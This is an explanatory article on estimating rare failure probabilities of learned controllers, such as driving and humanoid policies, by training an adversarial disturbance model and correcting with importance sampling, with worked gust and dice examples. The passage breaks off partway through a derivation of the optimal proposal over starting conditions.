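# Estimating rare failure probabilities of learned control policies with an adversarial environment

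## Why does plain Monte Carlo need so many runs to measure a rare failure?

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into its next action, such as steering and braking for a car or joint torques for a walking robot. The rule is learned through training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a reward and adjusts. Engineers who want to use such a policy need to know how often it will fail, and for a good policy the answer may be once in a million runs. Plain Monte Carlo, which runs the policy and counts the failures, then takes too long to be practical. The alternative is to train a second policy, the adversary, which makes failures common by controlling the gusts, the sensor errors or the other drivers around the machine, and then to correct the count for the adversary's influence.

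### Policies, rollouts and failures

The policy under test is the trained controller whose failure probability an evaluator wants to know. The evaluator keeps this policy fixed during the test. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from a starting state until the task ends or a failure occurs. It can take place in the physical world or in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings change over time.

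Two rollouts of the same policy differ because parts of the environment are random, such as the wind, camera noise, and the moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The nominal distribution is the probability model of that randomness under normal conditions. Engineers specify it from expert knowledge or fit it to data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The evaluator also needs a precise definition of failure. In an aviation example from the survey, a failure occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Each rollout then yields a binary failure indicator, which is 1 if the rollout contains a failure and 0 if it does not.

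In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained two policies as test cases. One drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The nominal distribution generates the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. The other controls a simulated humanoid with 21 joint movements and has to keep it standing. Each rollout starts from a standing pose drawn from the nominal distribution, and the policy fails if the head drops below a fixed height.

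Proving that a network never fails by inspecting it is feasible for small networks, according to Corso and colleagues, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. For those, the evaluator has to treat the policy as a black box, feeding it situations and observing what happens.

### The cost of counting

The failure probability p is the chance that one rollout under the nominal distribution ends in a failure. Plain Monte Carlo estimates p by drawing N independent rollouts from that distribution, counting the failures k, and reporting k/N. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, but the scatter of individual estimates around p is a problem when failures are rare.

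The failure indicator of a single rollout takes only the values 0 and 1, so its square equals itself, and the average of both is p. Its variance, the average of the square minus the square of the average, is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, which gives the count k a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing the count by N divides its variance by N²:

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/N

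The standard error is the square root of that. For a rare event the standard error on its own is misleading. With p at one in a million and 10,000 rollouts it comes to 0.00001, which looks admirably small until one notices that it is ten times the quantity being measured. The useful measure is the relative error e, the standard error divided by p:

e = √((1 − p)/(pN)), and hence N = (1 − p)/(p e²)

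Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the same formula in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. They note that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which they consider possible in safety-critical work, requires 10¹¹ samples to keep the relative error under 10 percent. The table shows the number of samples needed for three policies and the computing time on one machine, assuming a rollout takes one second.

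| Failure probability p | Rollouts for a 10% relative error | Failures to expect | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | about 100 | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 100 million | about 100 | 3.2 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 100 billion | about 100 | 3,200 years |

The third column explains the others, because precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator has seen. A 10 percent relative error takes about a hundred failures, however rare they are. A policy that is a thousand times safer therefore needs a thousand times as many rollouts to measure equally well, and halving the relative error takes four times as many. Faster simulators and more machines only divide the time by a constant, and the next improvement in the policy cancels that gain.

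If the evaluator stops too early, any estimate it reports will be far from p, even though such estimates are correct on average. For example, if p is again one in a million and the evaluator runs 100,000 rollouts, about nine times in ten it sees no failure and reports zero. In the remaining cases it reports one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times too high.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated an automated car over 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway, among vehicles whose behaviour they had modelled on recorded human driving. The car crashed in about 1.58 of every 10 million tests. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests, with about thirty expected crashes, to bring the half-width of the confidence interval down to 30 percent of the estimated crash rate. The formula gives the same number of tests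 if this is a 90 percent interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, since (1.645/0.3)² divided by the crash rate is 190 million.

Uesato and colleagues needed 510,000 plain Monte Carlo rollouts to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. That is a loose standard, and the humanoid looks like an easier case because it fell about once in 110,000 rollouts. Training the policy had taken fewer than 300,000 rollouts. They ran 20 million to get a reference value accurate to within 20 percent.

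### What a record without failures shows

Often the evaluator runs out of rollouts before seeing a failure. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the failure-free rollouts still put an upper limit on the true failure probability p. The chance of N such rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were above 3/N, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 percent. So 3/N is a 95 percent upper limit on p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million failure-free rollouts support the claim that p is below three in a million, but not that it is below one in a million, even though it could be as low as one in a billion.

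The limit also assumes that rollouts are independent, that the nominal distribution matches normal conditions, and that the policy stays the same. Retraining changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count of rollouts restarts from zero. This is a serious problem for developers who revise their software often, and Feng and colleagues complain that developers spend the full amount of time and money again for each new development.

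It can take many runs to see even one failure. A test of the humanoid with 300,000 rollouts, as many as its entire training used, would still have had a 6.5 percent chance of seeing no falls. On the hardware that Uesato and colleagues used, the expected time to the first fall was 77 hours. Evaluations are usually much shorter than training, so a team running one of ordinary length would probably have concluded that the policy did not fall.

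Plain Monte Carlo cannot rank policies that have not failed during testing. Suppose one policy fails once in a million rollouts and another once in a hundred million. After 100,000 rollouts each, the worse policy has a 90 percent chance of showing no failures and the better one a 99.9 percent chance, so the evaluator will most likely see none from either. DeepMind's researchers met this problem when they compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at even intervals during training. By the end of the evaluation, 36 had never failed, and plain Monte Carlo gave no reason to prefer one of these to another, although some were much less reliable than others. Telling two policies apart by counting requires failures from both. If one fails with probability p and the other half as often, each needs about 24/p rollouts before the expected gap between their estimated failure rates reaches two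 standard errors.

### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known version of this argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to be shown to be as safe as human drivers. They used the American traffic death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. By the zero-failure calculation, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they meet it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent at the same confidence level would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven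 about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The fleet is dated, but the benchmark has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA figure of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 74 people injured per 100 million miles. The agency's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles that year, or 188 per 100 million miles. The table applies the two RAND calculations to these newer rates.

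| Event | Rate per 100 million miles in the RAND report | Recent official rate | Miles without the event, 95% confidence | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 1.10 (2025) | 272 million | 8.7 billion |
| Injury | 77 | 74 (2024) | 4 million | 130 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 188 (2024) | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Road testing can thus measure crash rates and, with more time, injury rates. Death rates are the hardest to measure this way, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone and would need other methods.

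One contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody builds such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The contributor would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineering evidence makes it 90 percent likely that a car's fatal failure rate is one in a billion miles, and 10 percent likely that a hidden flaw raises it to one in 10 million. Ten million miles without a fatal failure would reduce the probability of the flaw from 10 percent to about 4. The rule of three, applied to the same record, supports a much weaker conclusion, an upper limit of one fatal failure in 3.3 million miles. But the stronger conclusion depends on the 90 percent figure, which came from outside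 the test, and the same contributor grants that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Finding a failure is not measuring the risk

Because failures are hard to find by chance, much of the research on testing learned controllers focuses on searching for them, but finding failures does not measure risk. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in their survey. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing sequence with the highest probability under the nominal distribution. Failure probability estimation means estimating p, the total probability of all failing sequences. A developer can find many bugs with falsification alone, but acceptance and certification require an estimate of p.

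A method that finds failures quickly can be very poor at estimating their probability. Uesato and colleagues point out that if an evaluator knew the chance of failure from each starting condition, the fastest way to obtain a failure would be to repeatedly run the condition most likely to fail. This procedure ignores how often that condition occurs in normal use, so it reveals almost nothing about the failure probability p.

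The most likely failure is also a poor guide to the total failure probability. Suppose a drone crashes in one gust pattern that has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and in 10,000 others that each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Those 10,000 patterns together make up 99 percent of the failure probability, so fixing the most likely failure would prevent only about one crash in a hundred.

The failure probability p is a sum over failure modes, the distinct ways of failing, so the estimate needs every mode that contributes a noticeable share. A mode that never appears in the tests counts as zero. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes falsification methods, which search for failures, as tending to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Corso and colleagues illustrate this in their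 rare-event paper with a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, where a method that searches for the most likely failure concentrated on one mode. If such a pendulum falls left and right equally often, an evaluator who only sees it fall left will report half the true probability.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making estimation the goal because an evaluator that estimates the failure probability also finds failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely ones. Given enough rollouts, plain Monte Carlo delivers all three results, because it produces every failure mode in its true proportion, even if nobody knows beforehand which modes exist. An adversary that concentrates the tests on failures removes that guarantee. Importance sampling corrects for the distortion by reweighting the failures that the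 adversary produces, but it cannot account for a mode that the adversary never reaches.

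## How can tests in a distorted environment give the true failure rate?

Kahn (1957) illustrates the correction with two loaded dice in *Monte Carlo*, a draft he wrote with Irwin Mann at the RAND Corporation. Fair dice total three in 2 of their 36 combinations, or one throw in 18. Kahn loads both dice so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time instead of a sixth. A total of three then appears in two throws out of nine, four times as often as with fair dice, so he counts each one as a quarter. The average result is still 1/18, but reaching the same accuracy takes about a fifth as many throws. He can calculate the quarter from how he loaded the dice, without knowing the answer in advance.

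Kahn wanted to estimate the chance that a nuclear particle gets through a thick radiation shield. Very few do, so he recommended simulating forward collisions, long forward jumps and small energy losses more often than they naturally occur, then correcting for the excess. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) found the idea in two papers from June 1949, one by Kahn and one by Gerald Goertzel. They first called it quota sampling and renamed it importance sampling in 1950. The statistician W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey researchers had long used versions of it. In 1953, Kahn and Marshall's *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, published in an operations research journal, presented it as one of three general ways to reduce the number of samples needed. A particle crossing a shield is like a well-trained controller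 crashing, since both are rare results of a long chain of random steps.

### The identity

In a test of a controller, a rollout takes the place of the throw. Let x stand for all the random disturbances in one rollout, and f(x) for the failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Let p₀(x) be the probability of x under the nominal distribution, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, the one that the adversary produces. The failure probability p is then the sum of f(x)p₀(x) over all rollouts, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

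p = Σ f(x) p₀(x) = Σ f(x) [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts drawn from q. The quantity being averaged is f(x)w(x), where w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. (For continuous disturbances such as wind speed, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.) So the evaluator runs N rollouts against the adversary, writes down the weight of each one that fails and a zero for each one that does not, and takes the mean:

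estimate of p = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

If the adversary makes a failing rollout a thousand times more likely than under normal conditions, that rollout counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The evaluator can compute a weight without knowing anything about the network inside the policy. The policy and the simulator respond to a given gust in the same way whether chance or the adversary produced it, so their share of the rollout's probability is the same in p₀ and q and cancels, as Corso and colleagues show for controllers that act over many steps. Only the probability of the disturbances remains. The evaluator must know this probability under both distributions, so the adversary must choose its disturbances at random with known probabilities.

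### Failures the adversary must not rule out

In a simple example, a controller has to get through ten steps. A gust hits with probability 0.1, independently at each step, and the controller fails if six or more gusts hit. The failure probability p is 1.469 × 10⁻⁴, or about one rollout in 6,800.

Now suppose an adversary produces a gust at each of the first six steps and leaves the last four to chance. Every rollout fails. Six gusts in a row have a probability of 0.1⁶ under normal conditions and 1 under the adversary, and the probabilities for the last four steps cancel, so every rollout has a weight of exactly one in a million. The estimate is therefore one in a million every time the evaluator repeats the test, which is 147 times too low. There are 210 ways to place exactly six gusts in ten steps, and this adversary only produces the one in which they all come first.

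The identity fails here because it divides by q(x), which is zero for the other 209 patterns. The support condition requires q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p₀(x) > 0, that is, for every x that fails and has a nonzero nominal probability.

Under that condition the estimate is unbiased, and the proof is short. A rollout drawn from q can only be one for which q(x) > 0, so the average of f(x)w(x) is

Σ f(x) [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x) = Σ f(x) p₀(x), with both sums over the x for which q(x) > 0

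This sum leaves out only the terms of the full sum for p where q(x) = 0. The support condition ensures that f(x)p₀(x) = 0 for each of those terms, so the sum still equals p. Averaging over N rollouts does not change the expected value. If the condition fails, some of the missing terms are positive, and the expected value of the estimate is p minus the total probability of the failures the adversary cannot produce.

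The condition applies only to failures, so an adversary may exclude harmless rollouts altogether, and a good one mostly does. But an evaluator testing a black box does not know beforehand which rollouts are harmless. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on sampling methods, Owen (2018) recommends making q positive wherever the nominal distribution is, as a safe choice. An adversary can do this by drawing from the nominal distribution some of the time.

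### The variance, and the adversary that would remove it

The adversary also determines how widely the estimate scatters. The variance of a single rollout's result is the average of its square minus p². Because f is 0 or 1, and because w(x)q(x) = p₀(x), the average of the square simplifies:

Σ f(x) w(x)² q(x) = Σ f(x) w(x) p₀(x)

The sum on the right is p multiplied by the average weight of a failure, taken over failures in the proportions in which they occur under normal conditions. Call that average w̄. Then

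variance of the estimate = (p w̄ − p²)/N

and the number of rollouts needed for a relative error e is

N = (w̄/p − 1)/e²

In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so w̄ is 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − p)/(pe²). An adversary saves rollouts if it brings w̄ below 1, which requires making the failures that matter more likely than they normally are. If it makes some failures less likely, their weights rise above 1, and w̄ can rise with them without limit. Owen warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance, which is a danger when q falls towards zero faster than the nominal distribution.

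The best possible adversary would bring the variance down to zero. For that, every rollout must give the same result. The average result is p, so every rollout has to fail and has to have the weight p. Setting p₀(x)/q(x) = p for the failing rollouts gives

q*(x) = f(x) p₀(x)/p

The zero-variance distribution keeps the failures in their natural proportions, excludes all other rollouts, and divides by p, the true failure probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A single rollout drawn from it would give p exactly.

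Nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains p. To compute the weight of even one rollout, the evaluator would need q*(x), and therefore p, which the test is meant to estimate. An evaluator could draw perfect samples from q* by running the ordinary simulation and keeping only the rollouts that fail. But in the gust example each sample would take about 6,800 rollouts, and the failures give no information about p without a record of how many rollouts it took to collect them.

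Kahn constructs the zero-variance scheme for his dice. The first die comes up one or two with equal probability, and the second always brings the total to three, so every throw of the pair succeeds. The first result is three times as likely as with a fair die and the second six times as likely, so each success counts as 1/18. But Kahn could only design this scheme because he knew which second result would succeed after each first one. He adds that such a scheme always exists, but that finding it takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem.

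The formula is still useful as a target. For example, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* trains its adversary towards a relaxed version of q*. Even an adversary that only partly matches q* can eliminate most of the tests that would otherwise be needed.

### The gust example in full

A modest adversary for the ten-step controller raises the probability of a gust from 0.1 to 0.6 at every step. Under it, each gust multiplies the weight by 0.1/0.6 and each calm step by 0.9/0.4. A rollout with six gusts therefore has the weight

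(0.1/0.6)⁶ × (0.9/0.4)⁴ = 5.49 × 10⁻⁴

Each gust that replaces a calm step divides a rollout's weight by 13.5, so a rollout with seven gusts has a weight of 4.07 × 10⁻⁵. The table lists all the ways to fail.

| Gusts in the rollout | Nominal probability | Probability under the adversary | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.378 × 10⁻⁴ | 25.1% | 5.49 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5% | 4.07 × 10⁻⁵ |
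| 8 | 3.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.1% | 3.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0% | 2.23 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6% | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All failures | 1.469 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.3% | |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row gives back the second column, as the identity requires. Averaging the weights in their nominal proportions gives w̄ = 5.18 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by p gives 3.52, and so

N = (3.52 − 1)/0.1² ≈ 252

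Plain Monte Carlo needs about 680,600 rollouts for the same 10 percent relative error, or 2,700 times as many.

A typical test of 253 rollouts might contain 160 failures: 63 with six gusts, 54 with seven, 31 with eight, 10 with nine and 2 with ten. Counting each failure equally would give a failure rate of 63 percent. The failures' weights add up to 0.0369, and dividing this by 253 gives an estimate of 1.46 × 10⁻⁴, within 1 percent of the true value. A less typical test would be further off, usually by about 10 percent.

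Fewer rollouts are needed because failures are now common and the ones that contribute most to p all have the same weight. Rollouts with exactly six gusts make up 94 percent of p, and they share a weight because each has the same mix of gusts and calm steps, so the estimate depends mostly on how many of them occur. The adversary is not ideal, because three in five of the failures it produces have seven or more gusts, and together these contribute only 6 percent of p. If all failures had the same weight, 58 rollouts would be enough at a failure rate of 63 percent. No fixed gust probability can achieve this, and 0.6 is very nearly the best one. Getting closer to q* requires an adversary whose gust probability depends on the gusts so far, as Kahn's second die depends on the first.

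The gain grows as failures become rarer. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, works through a similar case, the chance of at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. The best fixed bias is a coin that lands heads 85 percent of the time, which centres the tests on the most likely way for the event to happen. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes about 540 sequences of tosses with that coin and more than 4 × 10¹⁴ with a fair one. (Biondini describes the gain as ten orders of magnitude, but his own figures give nearly twelve.) The event is about 600 million times rarer than the controller's failure, but estimating it with the biased coin takes only about twice as many runs.

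Biondini's result depends on knowing the problem well enough to pick the right bias. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) had to learn the bias by training an adversary. They tested it on a runway problem simple enough for the failure probability to be calculated exactly. That probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so the event is about as rare as Biondini's. From 10 million samples they estimated 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million plain rollouts would almost certainly have contained no failures, so the adversary helped a great deal, but the standard error is still over 30 percent of the true probability.

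### Why a high failure rate is not enough

An adversary that often makes the policy fail can still give an unreliable estimate of the failure rate. Owen illustrates the problem with a software project of ten tasks whose durations vary at random. The project takes 18 days on average, and he wants the probability that it takes more than 70. His first attempt multiplies the average length of every task by four, which raises the project's average to about 72 days and makes long delays common. But in 10,000 simulated projects, a single one carried 43 percent of the total weight, so the estimate depended largely on that run. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project, and left alone the tasks that seldom cause a long delay. With 200,000 runs, he obtained a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a variance about 1,200 times smaller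 than that of plain Monte Carlo.

The ten-step controller gives an exact example of the same thing. The adversary that forced gusts in the first six steps will satisfy the support condition if we lower the gust probability in those steps to 0.95 and leave it at 0.1 in the last four. Under this adversary 82 percent of rollouts fail, compared with 63 percent under the one that uses 0.6 throughout. Yet estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent would take about 55 million rollouts, 80 times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. Nine in ten of this adversary's failures have gusts in all of the first six steps, a pattern that accounts for only 0.7 percent of p. Failures with only two or three gusts in those steps account for 43 percent of p, and this adversary makes them rarer than they are in ordinary simulation. When one occurs, its weight can exceed 1,000.

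*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) gives the expected number of tests until the first failure as one divided by the failure rate under the proposal. Many proposals achieve a high failure rate, but the rate does not show which of them represent most of the failure probability. Lipkis and Agogino also tested collision-avoidance software for small drones, and their adversary brought aircraft within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other in 97 percent of runs. That figure is not enough to calculate how often such encounters would happen in normal flight.

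As a rule of thumb, the lecture slides *Importance Sampling* suggest that the event should be neither rare nor certain under the proposal, with a rate of about one half. The zero-variance distribution breaks this rule, since all its rollouts fail. But the rule makes sense for simple adversaries with a single setting, such as one gust probability for all steps. Such an adversary can make failure nearly certain only by producing far more gusts than a normal failure involves, which makes typical failures rare again.

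An adversary that works well for estimating the rate of one failure can also give very poor estimates of anything else. Kahn observed that a simulation designed to estimate how many particles penetrate a shield gives a bad estimate of how many bounce off it. The gust test has the same problem. Under normal conditions, 35 percent of rollouts have no gusts. With the gust probability at 0.6, only about one in 9,500 has none, so a test of 253 rollouts would most likely include no gust-free rollouts, and the evaluator would estimate their probability as zero. An evaluator who wants the rates of two quite different failures, such as a collision and a stall, may therefore need a separate adversary for each.

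## What would the ideal adversary do at each step?

The zero-variance distribution assigns a probability to every complete rollout, but an adversary has to choose each disturbance during the run, before it knows what the next one will be. Most tests also have far too many complete rollouts to list. When Corso and colleagues tested their pendulum controller, they applied one of five torques at each of 20 steps, which allows 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. But the pendulum's situation at any moment can be described by just its angle, its angular velocity and the time. The zero-variance distribution can be rewritten as a rule that uses these three numbers to assign a probability to each of the five torques. A modest neural network can represent such a rule.

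### The test as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. During training, the policy is the agent. For testing, Corso and colleagues use an adversarial Markov decision process, in which the adversary is the agent and its actions are the disturbances. The policy under test is now fixed, so it becomes part of the environment, like the car's engine and tyres. The adversary's reward measures how close the run comes to failure.

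They illustrate this with a test that Koren and colleagues built in 2018, involving a self-driving car and a pedestrian. At each step, the adversary chooses how the pedestrian moves and how large an error the car's sensors make. The car's software responds to the faulty reading, and the simulator computes the next positions of the car and the pedestrian. The software's response is therefore part of what happens between the adversary's choice and the next state.

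*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also describes the environment as an opponent with its own policy. In one test, a car turns left across a junction and the adversary drives the only other vehicle. In another, a controller lands a simulated spacecraft and the adversary perturbs the commands sent to the engines, to mimic controller errors. The evaluator chooses which random quantities the adversary controls, and this choice affects the precision of the estimate. Corso and colleagues cite an earlier result that the variance of the estimate falls as the adversary's actions gain influence over the next state.

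### Why the unknown dynamics cancel

Let s₀ be the starting state, x₁ the first disturbance, s₁ the state that follows it, and so on. Under normal conditions the disturbance x has probability p₀(x|s) in state s, and under the adversary it has probability q(x|s). The next state s′ then follows with probability P(s′|s, x), which covers the simulator's physics and the policy's response. The nominal probability of a rollout is

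P(s₀) × p₀(x₁|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, x₁) × p₀(x₂|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, x₂) × …

and its probability under the adversary is

P(s₀) × q(x₁|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, x₁) × q(x₂|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, x₂) × …

Nobody can usually write down P(s′|s, x) for a car with a neural network at the wheel. But the same factors appear in both products, so they cancel when the evaluator divides the first by the second:

w = [p₀(x₁|s₀)/q(x₁|s₀)] × [p₀(x₂|s₁)/q(x₂|s₁)] × …

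The importance weight of a rollout is the product of one ratio per step. A step where the adversary behaves normally contributes a factor of 1. Because the ratios multiply, small errors in the adversary's probabilities can build up over a long rollout.

This requires what Xu and colleagues call grey-box access: the evaluator knows the nominal disturbance model and can set the disturbance at each step, but does not know the dynamics. The evaluator does not need to start runs from arbitrary states. The adversary can base its choice on anything it observes, which in Xu and colleagues' version includes the action the policy has just chosen.

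Some simulators offer less than this. If a program generates its own gusts from a random seed, the evaluator can repeat a run exactly but cannot make gusts more likely. With a library of recorded traffic, the evaluator can replay any recorded manoeuvre, but someone has to fit a probability model to the recordings before the evaluator can assign a probability to a manoeuvre that nobody recorded.

### The ideal rule

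Let V(s) be the probability that a run in state s will end in failure if all further disturbances follow the nominal distribution. Then V(s₀) equals p, and at the end of a run V(s) is 1 if the run has failed and 0 otherwise.

Assume for now that the disturbance determines the next state, so that x in state s always leads to the same s′. The failure probability before a step is then the average of the failure probabilities after it:

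V(s) = Σ p₀(x|s) V(s′)

Dividing both sides by V(s) gives a set of terms that add up to 1. They can therefore serve as the adversary's probabilities:

q*(x|s) = p₀(x|s) V(s′)/V(s)

The ideal adversary multiplies the nominal probability of each disturbance by the failure probability after it and divides by the failure probability before it. A gust that triples the risk of failure becomes three times as likely, and one that leaves the risk unchanged keeps its usual probability. A disturbance after which the run can no longer fail never occurs. Corso and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer. The result also follows from Bayes' rule, because q*(x|s) is the probability of x under normal conditions given that the run is going to fail.

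The proof that this removes all variance takes two lines. At each step the ratio of nominal to adversarial probability is V(s)/V(s′), so for a rollout of n steps

w = [V(s₀)/V(s₁)] × [V(s₁)/V(s₂)] × … × [V(sₙ₋₁)/V(sₙ)] = V(s₀)/V(sₙ)

Every intermediate term appears once above the line and once below it. The adversary never enters a state from which failure is impossible, so every rollout fails and V(sₙ) is 1. The weight is therefore V(s₀), which is p, whichever way the run failed. (If the starting state is random, the adversary has to choose it by the same rule, as if it were one more disturbance. Otherwise each rollout's weight is the failure probability from its own starting state.)

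Following the rule exactly requires knowing V, the failure probability in every state the run might reach, which is more information than p alone. But the adversary can use an approximation of V, and as long as the support condition holds, errors in it only increase the number of rollouts needed. Methods for training an adversary differ largely in how they approximate V.

### The rule applied to the gusts

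In the ten-step gust example, V is easy to calculate because the state is just two numbers: the steps remaining and the gusts still needed to reach six. At the start, V is 1.469 × 10⁻⁴. After a gust in the first step, the controller fails if at least five more arrive in the remaining nine steps, which has probability 8.909 × 10⁻⁴. The first gust makes failure 6.06 times as likely, so the ideal adversary raises the probability of that gust from 0.1 to 0.606.

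In the second step, the probability is 0.56 if the first step had a gust and 0.67 if it was calm. By the sixth step, the possible values are much further apart.

| Gusts in the first five steps | Failure probability from there | Ideal gust probability in step six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never arises |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00046 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

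If only one gust has occurred in the first five steps, the controller can fail only if there is a gust at every remaining step, so the adversary produces all of them. If five have occurred, the sixth can come at any of the five remaining steps, so the adversary raises the gust probability much less. After the sixth gust, the controller has failed regardless of what follows, and the gust probability returns to 0.1.

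A fixed gust probability of 0.6 almost exactly matches how often the ideal adversary produces a gust at each step. The ten steps are interchangeable, so the ideal adversary produces a gust at any given step in 60.6 percent of its rollouts. The fixed adversary produces the right number of gusts on average but does not adjust for how many it has already produced. It therefore falls short of six gusts in 37 percent of rollouts and often exceeds six in the rest. Two simple rules correct most of these errors.

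| Adversary | Rollouts that fail | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Gust probability 0.6 throughout | 63% | 252 |
| 0.6 until the sixth gust, then 0.1 | 63% | 166 |
| The same, with certain gusts once failure needs one at every remaining step | 100% | 43 |
| Ideal rule | 100% | 1 |

The first correction leaves the failure rate unchanged. It saves rollouts because surplus gusts no longer affect the weights, so the failures have more equal weights. The second correction stops the adversary from wasting rollouts that could still have failed.

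Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the left-turn test, where the adversary had to learn its behaviour and the true crash probability was 1.7 in a million. The other car tended to accelerate aggressively at the start of a run and then drive as it normally would. The ideal rule would produce this pattern if the early acceleration largely decided whether the cars collided. The adversary behaved much the same way each time they retrained it with a different random seed.

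### Randomness beyond the adversary's control

The proof assumed that the disturbance determines the next state. Corso and colleagues say this assumption is common in safety testing but may not hold in general. It holds if the adversary controls every source of randomness and the policy is deterministic. Otherwise the next state depends partly on chance, and the intermediate terms no longer cancel, because the adversary has to use the failure probability averaged over all possible next states, while the run continues from only one of them.

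Even a little randomness outside the adversary's control increases the number of rollouts needed. Suppose that six gusts make the controller fail only half the time, depending on a coin toss that the adversary can't see or influence. An adversary following the ideal rule for gusts still produces at least six in every rollout, but only half of the rollouts now fail. Each failure has a weight of twice the new failure probability, and the other rollouts count as zero. Estimating the probability with a relative error of 10 percent now takes 100 rollouts instead of one.

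Uesato and colleagues consider a more restrictive case, in which the evaluator controls only the start of a run, by choosing the humanoid's initial pose or the 12 numbers that describe the driving track. They assume the evaluator can neither observe nor control any later randomness, whether from the environment or the policy. This is realistic for physical tests. On a test track, engineers can choose a car's speed and the position of a dummy pedestrian, but not the wind.

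Let x now be a starting condition and V(x) the probability that a run from it fails. The evaluator draws x from a proposal q(x) and counts each failure as p₀(x)/q(x). Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal is proportional to p₀(x)√V(x), not to p₀(x)V(x) as the rule for single steps would suggest.

The variance depends on the average of the square of a single result. A run from x fails with probability V(x), so this average is

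Σ q(x) V(x) [p₀(x)/q(x)]² = Σ p₀(x)² V(x)/q(x)

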